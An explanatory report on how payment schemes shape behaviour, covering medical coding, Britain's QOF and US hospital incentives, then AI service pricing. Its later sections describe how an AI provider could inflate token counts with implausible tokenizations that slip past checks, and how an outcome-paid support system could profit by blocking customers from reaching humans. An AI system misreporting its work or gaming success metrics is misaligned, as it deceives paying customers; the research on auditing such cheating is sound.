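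Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, explain that doctors gain from higher risk scores only if their contract with the insurer gives them a share. An insurer that pays its doctors ordinary fees keeps the extra money. Medicare reduces every plan's scores to offset the general rise in coding, so a plan that records diagnoses conservatively loses money because of other plans' coding.

### Do AI documentation tools increase billing?

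Many American doctors now use AI scribes, which record the conversation with a patient and draft the medical note. Other AI tools search medical records for diagnoses the hospital could add to its bill. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* cites a survey in which 28 per cent of clinicians used AI for documentation and coding in 2026, up from 21 per cent in 2024.

The most careful study so far is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It used difference-in-differences to compare 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, over 1.2 million visits. It measured billing in relative value units, the scale on which Medicare bases doctors' fees. Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,000 a year at Medicare's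 rates. They saw 0.8 more patients a week, but billing per visit rose by only 0.04 units. If an average visit is worth 1.5 units, the additional patients account for about two-thirds of the increase in weekly billing.

On this evidence, scribes raise billing slightly, mostly because doctors see more patients. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, which could bias the comparison, though the two groups' billing had followed similar trends beforehand. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the increase per visit came from upcoding, more accurate coding or additional care.

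Other figures are larger and less reliable. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute analysis in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco estimate. A Virginia system reported 11 per cent more billable work and 14 per cent more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit, but Dai and colleagues took those numbers from the company that sells the scribe.

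Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, all six billed a growing share of visits at the two highest levels. At one, the share among new patients rose from 60.5 to 80 per cent. The data can't establish that scribes caused the increase, because the study had no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. The data also can't establish the paper's conclusion that fraud is unlikely.

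Hospital bills give more reason for suspicion. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed hospital claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. At some maternity hospitals, recorded anaemia from blood loss rose from 4 per cent of admissions in 2022 to 12.3 per cent in early 2025, while blood transfusions rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. This gap alone proves little, because milder anaemia doesn't require a transfusion. But when one insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with an especially steep rise, fewer than 20 per cent met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

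Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* describes a similar pattern that the insurers found in bowel surgery. In the hospitals where coding had grown fastest, more patients counted as complex, yet they did not stay longer or need more intensive care, transfusions or repeat operations. The insurers estimate that more intensive coding cost them $942 million between 2023 and 2025.

The AHA replies that hospitals are treating older and sicker patients while simpler cases move to outpatient clinics. This could explain a gradual rise everywhere, but it poorly explains a jump in a minority of hospitals without a matching increase in treatment. The insurers' case against AI is also weak. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI coding tools and relied on the fact that coding rose as the tools spread. They also note that human coders had already been moving patients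 into better-paid categories for years.

In October 2025, without waiting for better evidence, Cigna began automatically paying for many high-level visits at the rate one level lower unless the notes clearly justified the higher one. Dai and colleagues warn that if insurers cut their basic rates to offset heavier coding, doctors who never adopted the tools will be paid less for the same work.

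## Does paying doctors for results improve care?

Under a fee or a budget, a doctor earns the same whether or not the patient gets better. Pay for performance is meant to change this, though most schemes reward something only loosely related to getting better. If a 60-year-old man has diabetes and high blood pressure, an insurer could pay his doctor for a recorded action, such as measuring his blood pressure. The doctor controls this completely, but can do it carelessly and still be paid. The insurer could instead pay for an intermediate measure, such as getting the pressure below a target. This is closer to what matters, but it also depends on whether the man takes his tablets. Or the insurer could pay for a final outcome he cares about, such as not having a stroke. But he may have a stroke despite excellent care or avoid one despite poor care, and it could take ten years to find out.

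### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) make the best-known theoretical objection to such schemes in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

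In their model, a worker divides his effort between several tasks, and the employer can reward only those it can measure. If the tasks compete for his time, more effort on one means less on another. When the measurement is exact, the best reward for an extra hour on the measured task is

value of that hour − (hours it takes from the unmeasured task × value of each of those hours)

Suppose an extra hour of blood-pressure checks is worth £100 to a family doctor's patients, but takes half an hour from listening to their other complaints. If listening is worth £120 an hour, the best reward for that hour of checks is 100 − 0.5 × 120 = £40. If listening is worth £200 an hour, the best reward is zero, even if the insurer can count the checks perfectly. Where the best reward is positive, it is smaller if the measure is noisy and the doctor dislikes risk.

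In the extreme case, the worker doesn't mind how he splits his effort between the two tasks, so any bonus for the measured one draws all his effort to it. An employer who needs both tasks done should then pay a fixed wage. This assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus, which seems reasonable for doctors.

Rewarding one task can also help with another. A patient who comes in for a blood-pressure check may mention a lump, so rewarding the check can have benefits beyond the check itself. Where tasks compete for a doctor's attention, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting them between people. A practice could pay a nurse a bonus for routine checks and pay the doctor a salary for everything else.

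### Britain's family doctors

The largest test of these ideas in primary care began in April 2004, when the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) for family doctors throughout the United Kingdom. It originally awarded practices points on more than 150 indicators, most of them recorded actions or intermediate measures, and accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of practices' income. According to *How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?*, an average practice could earn up to £41,250 for clinical care in the first year and £68,750 in the second, and the scheme raised doctors' incomes by 25 per cent.

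Care was already improving before 2004, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the scheme's effect. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies and, where the data allowed, compared each indicator with its earlier trend. The table shows the median difference from that trend, in percentage points.

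| What the scheme rewarded | One year after rewards began | Three years after rewards began | Three years after rewards ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple actions, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex actions, such as eye screening in diabetes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate measures, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
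| All indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |

The rewards clearly changed what doctors did, or at least what they recorded, in the first year. The effect was largest where performance had been poor and where the action took special effort to arrange, while intermediate measures barely changed.

The three-year figures probably understate the benefit. They rest on the assumption that care would have kept improving at its earlier pace, which becomes implausible as performance approaches 100 per cent. If 85 per cent of patients already receive a test and the share has been rising by four points a year, it would reach 97 per cent after three years at that rate. A practice that reaches 93 per cent then appears to have got worse. Ho and colleagues left out indicators whose predicted level exceeded 100 per cent, but the same problem affects indicators with predicted levels just below that.

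Evidence on final outcomes is no more encouraging. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016) compared British death rates with those of other rich countries. Deaths from the conditions the scheme targeted fell by about 4 per 100,000 people more than expected from that comparison, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the scheme had no effect.

For 19 indicators that the scheme never rewarded, Ho and colleagues found no change after one year and a median decline of 1.9 points relative to trend after three years. Within this group, indicators for simple actions fell by 4.3 points. The multitask model predicts such a decline, but the decline is small and the estimate has the same problem with extrapolating trends. Researchers could study only care that doctors recorded, while the model implies a greater risk to care that nobody records, such as listening.

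### Which patients count?

A target that applied to every patient would push doctors to treat people who are too frail to benefit or who don't want treatment. The scheme therefore lets practices exclude unsuitable patients. In 2005 they excluded 13 per cent of patients from the flu vaccination target, according to *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*.

Exclusions protect patients from overtreatment, but they also improve a practice's score. Suppose 70 of a practice's 100 patients with high blood pressure have it under control. If the practice excludes ten of the others, its score rises from 70 to 78 per cent without any change in care. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) found signs in Scottish data that practices excluded more patients when they had not yet reached the maximum payment.

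The payments were also poorly targeted. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the money available for different indicators with the lives and years of healthy life that the care could save, and found no relationship. So a doctor guided by the payments would not have put the most effort where it helped patients most.

### What happened when the money stopped?

Scotland abolished the scheme in April 2016, partly to give doctors more time for patients, but continued collecting data for three years. In *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) compared Scotland with England, which kept the scheme, on 16 indicators.

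After three years, ten of the measures had fallen significantly relative to England. The share of people with serious mental illness who had a recorded care plan was 40 percentage points lower, and the share of diabetic patients with a recorded foot check was 23 points lower. Blood pressure control was 13 to 19 points lower, depending on the patients' condition. Flu vaccination and the use of blood-thinning drugs in heart disease did not differ significantly.

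These figures mix changes in care with changes in record-keeping. Blood pressure counted as controlled only if the patient's latest reading in the past 12 or 15 months was on target, so a patient with no reading in that period counted as uncontrolled. Drug treatment hardly changed, which suggests that Scottish doctors went on treating people but measured and recorded less. Measuring less can still do harm, because a doctor who doesn't check a patient's blood pressure won't notice that it has risen.

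In England, recorded care has also risen and fallen with payment. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* found that checks for people with serious mental illness fell immediately when the scheme dropped rewards for them and rose immediately when it restored the rewards. Ho and colleagues compared the effects of introducing and removing rewards for 14 groups of indicators. Care had improved by a median of 1.4 points three years after the rewards began and worsened by 3.9 points three years after they ended. Payment may weaken doctors' own motivation, so that they do less after it ends than they did before it began. Better recording in the rewarded years would produce a similar pattern.

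Replacing the rewards may do less damage than removing them. Commissioners in Tower Hamlets, in east London, let practices leave the QOF without losing money if they joined a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of the 36 practices left and that their measured performance fell only slightly.

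### The scheme in 2026

The QOF still runs in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. England's version offers 582 points in 2026/27, 437 for clinical care and 145 for public health, according to NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026). It provides a much smaller share of practices' income than it used to. NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27* puts the cost of 18 new points at about £25 million. At that price, all 582 would cost about £810 million, or 6 per cent of the national contract.

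Practices earn points on a sliding scale between two thresholds:

points earned = (result − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

For the main blood-pressure indicator, a practice starts earning points when more than 40 per cent of its patients are on target, and earns the maximum of 38 at 85 per cent. A practice at 70 per cent earns about 25 points. Improving from 30 to 39 per cent earns nothing, and there is no financial reason to go beyond 85.

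This second problem matters most for practices in poor areas, where vaccination rates are often far below the lower threshold. NHS England has therefore added payments for improvement to its three childhood vaccination indicators. A practice must raise its rate by at least five percentage points to earn them. One indicator has usual thresholds of 86 and 96 per cent, so a practice that goes from 50 to 60 per cent would earn nothing under those thresholds, but it earns 5 of the 18 points under the new rule.

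Another change removes moderately and severely frail patients from the main blood-pressure targets, so doctors no longer have to exclude them one by one. NHS England imposed the year's changes after doctors' representatives rejected the contract, according to *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), a guide from the BMA, the British doctors' union.

### Bonuses and penalties for American hospitals

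In 2003 Medicare began a bonus programme with hospitals belonging to Premier, a network that bought supplies and compared quality data for its members. At first, hospitals in the top tenth for a condition received an extra 2 per cent on their payments for treating it, and those in the next tenth received 1 per cent. Most of the measures were recorded actions, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients.

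Lindenauer, Remus and colleagues (2007), in *Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement*, compared these hospitals with others that only published their scores. Over two years, the Premier hospitals improved by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more. But patients were no more likely to survive. Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012), in *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes*, followed death rates within 30 days for six years:

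| | At the start | After six years |
|---|---|---|
| 252 Premier hospitals | 12.33% | 11.82% |
| 3,363 other hospitals | 12.40% | 11.74% |

The programme included death rates among its measures for heart attacks and bypass surgery. Jha and colleagues found no greater effect on deaths for these than for heart failure and pneumonia, where it rewarded only actions. The small size of the bonus may be one reason. For the first three years, hospitals had to outperform others to receive it, so a hospital could improve a great deal and still get no bonus. From late 2006, Medicare also paid hospitals that reached a benchmark set in advance or improved a lot.

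Medicare's later readmissions penalty put more money at stake. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments by up to 3 per cent to hospitals whose patients are readmitted within 30 days more often than expected. A hospital can avoid readmissions by planning discharges better, but also by keeping returning patients in the emergency department or sending them home when they need a bed, and those who die at home do not count as readmissions.

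Risk-adjusted readmission rates fell after Congress announced in 2010 that Medicare would penalize hospitals with high rates, but Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) attribute about half of the apparent effect to a change in Medicare's claim forms. The change let hospitals list more diagnoses, which made their patients look sicker and so lowered the risk-adjusted rates.

Researchers still dispute whether the penalty also increased deaths. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) studied 8.3 million hospital stays and measured death rates in the 30 days after discharge. After the penalties began, the rise in the death rate was 0.25 percentage points larger than before among patients with heart failure and 0.40 points larger among those with pneumonia. The increase was mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away.

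Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) examined the same three conditions month by month. They found that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia had been rising for years, and did not rise faster after the announcement or the first penalties. Wadhera and colleagues' own results also give some reason to doubt that the penalty did harm, because they found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, a measure that includes deaths in hospital. Some patients who would once have died in hospital may instead have died soon after leaving it. The penalty applied to most American hospitals at once, so there was no good comparison group. There is only weak evidence that the penalty harmed patients, or that the fall in readmissions made them healthier.

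### How much of a death rate is luck?

Paying for survival itself avoids the problem of rewarding actions that don't help, but deaths after most operations are rare enough for chance to dominate. Suppose an insurer penalises any surgeon with five or more deaths in 100 operations. A good surgeon, whose patients each have a 3 per cent risk of dying, should lose three on average. The probability that he loses exactly k of them is

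(number of ways to choose k patients from 100) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

The probabilities of five or more deaths add up to 18 per cent, which is his chance of being penalised for bad luck. A worse surgeon, with a true death rate of 5 per cent, has a 44 per cent chance of having four deaths or fewer and avoiding the penalty.

If a region has 90 surgeons of the first kind and ten of the second, the insurer will penalise about 16 of the good ones and six of the others, so about three-quarters of the surgeons it penalises will be good.

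More operations reduce this problem, but only if the insurer also sets the cut-off sensibly:

| Operations | Deaths that trigger a penalty | 3% surgeon penalised | 5% surgeon escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 18% | 44% |
| 400 | 20 | 2% | 47% |
| 400 | 16 | 15% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 6% |

With a cut-off of 5 per cent, the worse surgeon escapes about half the time however many operations the insurer counts, because his long-run average is exactly 5 per cent. A cut-off of 4 per cent separates the two surgeons better. But a surgeon who operates 100 times a year needs ten years to reach 1,000 operations, and he may have improved or retired by then. An insurer can reach 1,000 in one year by pooling ten surgeons, but each surgeon then has only about a tenth of the influence on the result that decides his pay.

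### Choosing healthier patients

A surgeon can also reduce his death rate by refusing risky patients. Suppose 90 of the good surgeon's patients have a 2 per cent risk of dying and ten have a 12 per cent risk, for an average of 3 per cent. If he replaces those ten with patients whose risk is 2 per cent, his chance of a penalty falls from 18 to 5 per cent, although he operates no better. Birch expects any scheme that pays for outcomes to create this temptation.

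New York and Pennsylvania gave surgeons an indirect incentive to improve results in the early 1990s, when they began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery. These report cards carried no bonus or fine, but a bad score could damage a surgeon's reputation and reduce referrals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared Medicare patients in the two states with those elsewhere.

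The study looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, rather than only those who had surgery. Surgeons can lower the death rate among the patients they operate on by turning the sickest people away, but doing so doesn't change who has a heart attack.

After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. Patients and hospitals also became better matched, as supporters had hoped. But overall, treatment cost more and patients did worse, especially the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

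New York's published figures gave a very different impression. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) reported that the state's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell much less, from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent. The adjusted rate fell further because patients were recorded as sicker in 1992 than in 1989. This is hard to reconcile with Dranove and colleagues' finding unless hospitals had started to record more of their patients' risk factors. However, the two studies used different data, and Dranove's covered only older people.

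Risk adjustment should in principle remove the reward for refusing risky patients. It compares a surgeon's deaths with the number expected for patients like his. In the example, dropping the ten risky patients would reduce his expected deaths from three to two, and the insurer would lower his cut-off accordingly.

But the adjustment covers only risks that appear in the records. Suppose a woman's risk of dying in surgery is 10 per cent based on her records, but the surgeon can see that she is frail and puts it at 20 per cent. Operating on her would add 0.1 to the number of deaths the insurer expects among his patients, but 0.2 to the number he expects. He can therefore expect a better score if he refuses, even if she has a 40 per cent chance of dying without the operation. A larger sample would only make the insurer more certain of a comparison that is unfair to surgeons who accept such patients.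 And a perfect adjustment would still leave the good surgeon in the earlier example with an 18 per cent chance of a penalty, because all his patients had the same risk.

### A laboratory where the right answer is known

Laboratory experiments give the most favourable evidence for performance pay. Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care*, asked 87 students and 20 practising doctors to choose between zero and ten services for each of nine imaginary patients. As in similar experiments, the researchers converted the patients' benefits into donations, here for cataract surgery. Mildly ill patients benefited most from three services, moderately ill ones from five and severely ill ones from seven.

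Half of the participants began with a fee per service and half with capitation. All then repeated the same decisions with a bonus for coming within one service of the best quantity. The bonus raised the highest possible profit by 20 per cent, which Brosig-Koch and colleagues modelled on the QOF.

When doctors are paid a fee for each service, the most profitable choice without the bonus is to give a mildly ill patient ten services, which earns 10 units of experimental money. With the bonus, the most profitable choice is four services, which earns 12 units, while the ideal three would earn 10.7. The bonus therefore brings a selfish doctor to within one service of the ideal.

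| | Average distance from the best quantity, without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | 1.82 services | 0.63 services |
| Capitation | 1.77 services | 0.65 services |

Participants who cared only about profit would have missed the best quantity by an average of five services without the bonus and by exactly one with it. So most participants gave considerable weight to the patient even without the bonus, and with it many gave up a little profit to get the quantity exactly right.

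Under fees, the bonus helped mildly ill patients most, because they had received the most unnecessary care. Under capitation, it helped severely ill patients, whom participants had undertreated. Each extra unit of patient benefit cost the insurer 1.03 units of money under fees and 2.58 under capitation. The cost was lower under fees because the insurer saved money on unnecessary services.

All participants first made the decisions without the bonus, and no group repeated them under the original payment. So practice may explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

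A bonus of similar size cut errors by almost two-thirds in the laboratory, whereas the QOF's gains relative to the existing trend had largely disappeared after three years. The results probably differed mainly because the experimenters knew the best quantity of treatment for every patient. An insurer that knew this could check each treatment against it and would have little reason to worry about self-serving advice. In practice, insurers have to rely on guidelines, which don't suit every patient.

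The experiment also left out luck. The right number of services always produced the full benefit, so an insurer could judge a doctor on a single case, whereas a real surgeon can operate perfectly and still lose the patient. Participants made only one decision about each patient, and the bonus covered it, so they had no unmeasured task to neglect. They also couldn't turn anyone away or exaggerate how ill a patient was. Brosig-Koch and colleagues acknowledge that insurers may not be able to design such well-fitted bonuses outside the laboratory. They suggest the simpler rule of paying fees for patients who need a lot of care and capitation for those who need little. An insurer would then have to stop doctors from moving patients into whichever group pays better.

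## Should AI services be paid by use or by result?

Businesses that buy work from AI providers, the companies that run AI models, are in a similar position to patients. They can read the answer, but they often can't tell how much work it needed or how much the provider did. The model is usually a large language model, a program that generates text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol, and providers commonly charge a fixed price for each one.

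Per-token billing resembles fee-for-service because the seller decides how much work a request needs and also reports how much it did. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $6 generating them. If its model writes 100,000 more tokens than the customer needs, which is like overtreatment, the provider makes an extra $0.40 in profit. If the provider bills for 100,000 tokens that the model never wrote, like a doctor billing for a treatment that never took place, it keeps the full $1 because it had no generation costs.

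Many customers pay a flat subscription instead, which works more like capitation. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, warn that per-token billing can reward wordiness, while subscriptions can reward providers for cutting quality to save money. Their example is Claude Code, a programming agent that had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort at a middle level.

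Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that these changes increased the provider's profits. This is plausible for customers on a flat fee, but customers who paid per token would have brought in less revenue when the model did less work. The changes were also meant to make answers faster, so they are weak evidence of a profit motive.

### Inflating the token count

A text doesn't have a fixed number of tokens, because a model can build the same words from different pieces. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) describe a model that answers "Damascus" using two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the customer would see the same word.

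A dishonest provider could also appear to undercut honest ones by overstating how many tokens it used. If it advertises a price per token 20 per cent lower than theirs but reports 25 per cent more tokens, customers pay the same total (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) while thinking they have found a bargain.

One safeguard would be to make providers publish the probability that the model gave to each token. Splitting "Damascus" into "Da", "ma", "s", "cus" would then look suspicious, because a model would hardly ever choose that split. Providers also often limit the model to the most likely tokens, those that together make up, say, 95 per cent of the probability, which rules out some ways of splitting a word. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that uses only these tokens is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

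But a provider can make money without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true count if it isn't. They tried it on 600 requests with several models. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, a provider could use the program to overcharge customers by up to 11.2 per cent when the model chose from tokens covering 99 per cent of the probability. The maximum fell to 1.8 per cent at a limit of 95 per cent and 0.28 per cent at 90 per cent. These figures are for a setting that makes the output unusually varied, as people might want for creative writing. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of running the program.

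This shows that providers have an incentive to cheat and a workable way to do it, but not that any company has used it. The researchers acted as the dishonest provider themselves. They point out that carmakers falsified emissions data and banks manipulated markets despite the risk to their reputations. Those cases are a good reason to check token counts, but they aren't evidence that AI companies misreport them, which would break the companies' own terms of service.

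The temptation to overcharge may be greater in a competitive market. A provider with $100 of revenue and $60 of costs makes $40, so overcharging by 10 per cent, or $10, raises its profit by a quarter. If competition has cut its profit to $10, the same $10 overcharge doubles it.

### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging for characters instead of tokens. They prove that this is the only way of adding up prices token by token that removes the provider's incentive to misreport how it split a text. To remove that incentive, the price must be the same for every possible split. One possible split is into single characters, so the price must equal the sum of the characters' prices.

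A provider could switch without lowering its average margin by setting

price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

At $10 per million tokens and an average of one token for every four characters, this comes to $2.50 per million characters.

If providers charged by character, their margin would vary between answers, since texts that need more tokens per character cost more to generate. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a provider that had earned a 20 per cent margin on every answer would have lost money on 7.6 per cent of them. Answers to requests in languages other than English were among the most likely to lose money. Pricing by character could therefore give providers a reason to neglect those customers, much as capitation gives practices a reason to avoid sick patients. But a provider could charge more per character for scripts that need more tokens, as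 a crude form of risk adjustment.

Character pricing doesn't prevent padding, because the provider still earns more for a longer answer. It also doesn't help with the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Customers may pay for this reasoning, but they can't count its characters because they can't see it.

### Auditing the count

Another option is to keep per-token billing and audit it. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for an independent auditor who knows the model's token probabilities. The auditor sends requests to the provider and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer it gets back. The difference between the reported number and this average is the evidence of overcharging. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each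 answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × extra tokens reported)

Here λ is a small number that controls how much each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, the extra tokens average zero and the score does not tend to grow. The auditor accuses the provider only if the score passes 20, so the chance of ever accusing an honest provider is at most one in 20.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers set λ at 0.07. A provider that adds two tokens to every answer raises its score by about 14 per cent with each answer. Without random variation, the score would pass 20 after 23 answers. In the experiments, the test flagged dishonest providers within about 70 answers. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each of three models, with up to 100 answers per audit.

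All these providers were simulated. A real auditor could run the test on a model that anyone can download, but would need the provider's cooperation or a legal right of access to test a private one. The test also only compares the reported count with an honest count for the same text, so a provider could pass even if its answer were twice as long as the customer needed. Similarly, an insurer can confirm that a caesarean took place without learning whether the woman needed it.

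### Bills that nobody can predict

Padding is hardest to detect when customers don't know how much work a task should take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much work tasks take for coding agents, AI systems that read and edit software with little supervision. They ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each.

The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Most of these were tokens the model read rather than wrote, because an agent rereads the whole history of its work at every step. Customers pay for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, an agent reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over 20, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the reading.

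The same model working on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens in its most expensive run as in its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. Agents in the more expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

Customers also tended to pay more when the models failed. All eight models used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect which problems they are unable to solve.

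Neither experts nor the models could predict what a reasonable bill would be. Of the problems that experts thought would take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models consistently underestimated their own token use, and their estimates correlated only loosely with the actual figures (0.39 at best).

The differences between models may be like those between doctors' practice styles, so this waste isn't evidence that providers design models to run up bills. But if honest runs differ by a factor of two, a customer couldn't tell from a single bill that a provider had made its agent work 20 per cent longer than necessary.

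Some overuse starts with the customer. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that workplaces have ranked employees by how many tokens they use, and that Meta planned to limit its employees' spending on tokens. An employee whose firm pays the bill is in much the same position as a fully insured patient.

### What counts as a result?

If customers paid only for successful work, providers would bear the cost of padding and failed attempts. According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents encourages this kind of pricing. In its example, a company using AI for recruitment pays one price per candidate successfully screened and another per successful hire. The screening fee rewards an intermediate step, so it could encourage the system to approve weak candidates. The hiring fee is closer to what the company wants, but earning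 it also depends on the interviewers and on whether the candidate accepts.

The definition of success therefore matters as much as the price. Suppose a shop pays an AI provider $1 for each customer complaint its system resolves. Of 1,000 complaints, the system settles 600 and passes 200 to a human, while 200 customers give up and stop replying. If the contract counts those last 200 complaints as resolved, the provider receives $800, a quarter of it for people it failed to help. The provider also has a reason to make it hard to reach a human, since it earns $1 when a customer gives up and nothing when the system passes one on.

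The shop could instead pay only when customers confirm that the system solved their problem. But if only half of the satisfied customers reply, the provider receives $300 for 600 solved problems. To make up the difference, it has to charge about twice as much per confirmed case, which gives it more reason to pester customers for confirmation.

### Paying for a check only when it is worth it

Checking results properly costs money, and in most of the proposed contracts the customer pays for it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this cost uses up all the value of the deal. A provider can use a free model whose answers are worth nothing, or a better one that costs $1 to run and produces an answer worth $2. The customer can't tell them apart without a check that costs $1. To get the better model, she has to pay $1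 for the check and $1 for the answer, which leaves her with no gain. If she could trust the provider, the deal would create $1 of value.

Saig and colleagues propose first looking at a free but unreliable signal, then paying for a check only when that signal makes it worthwhile. They calculated the best contract of this kind from existing test data on three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The free signal was whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. For the paid check, people compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

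Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for any long answer without checking it, but checks short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that people preferred to the comparison answer. The provider then earns most by using GPT-4o, the best and most expensive of the three models. The customer gains $1.00 per request on average, 14 per cent more than under the best contract without this flexibility.

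No customer has bought anything on these terms. The gain depends on the assumptions that a preferred answer is worth $2 and that the provider only chooses between three models. The contract requires checks on short answers partly because GPT-4o mini tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o. A provider might get round this by telling the cheaper model to be brief.

Random checks could reduce the cost further. In the $2 example, the customer could promise to check one answer in ten and pay $10 for each good one she finds. The provider still earns $1 per good answer on average, but checking now costs her only $0.10 per answer, so she keeps $0.90. Rarer checks with larger payments would save her even more, but if checks were extremely rare, the provider would be working for a tiny chance of a very large payment, which few companies would accept. Taiwan's heavy fines for false insurance claims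 work on the same principle, since a large penalty can make up for infrequent checks.

### When the customer can leave at any time

Customers can usually cancel an AI service whenever they like, and this can undermine payment by result. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a provider that can secretly use either an expensive model or a cheap one. If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first, the provider receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses. It will therefore choose the model with the lower expected cost of reaching one success, which is

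cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

On a public leaderboard for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 per cent of problems at $27.03 per problem attempted, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 per cent at $8.05. Each success cost about $44 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet, so a provider paid by result would use Sonnet.

Velasevic and colleagues treat this as a failure of the contract because they assume the customer wants the better model. But a customer who can recognise a success may be better off with the cheaper one. Sonnet needs two attempts on average and Opus about 1.6. Sonnet is still cheaper overall unless each additional failed attempt costs the customer more than about $78 in delay or damage. Their objection is much stronger when failures do harm or go unnoticed.

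Paying only for a perfect record fails more clearly. If the customer leaves after the first failure, every record ends with a failure, so the provider is never paid and has no reason to use a good model.

The proposed solution is to pay a fixed sum at the end if the record is at least as likely to have come from the better model as from the cheaper one. For the two Claude models, each success multiplies the likelihood of the cheaper model, Sonnet, relative to the better one by 0.50 ÷ 0.61 = 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50 ÷ 0.39 = 1.28. After three successes and two failures, the product is 0.82³ × 1.28² ≈ 0.9, which is below 1, so the customer pays. After one success and one failure, it is about 1.05, so she pays nothing. In this case, the rule amounts to requiring success on at least 56 per cent of tasks.

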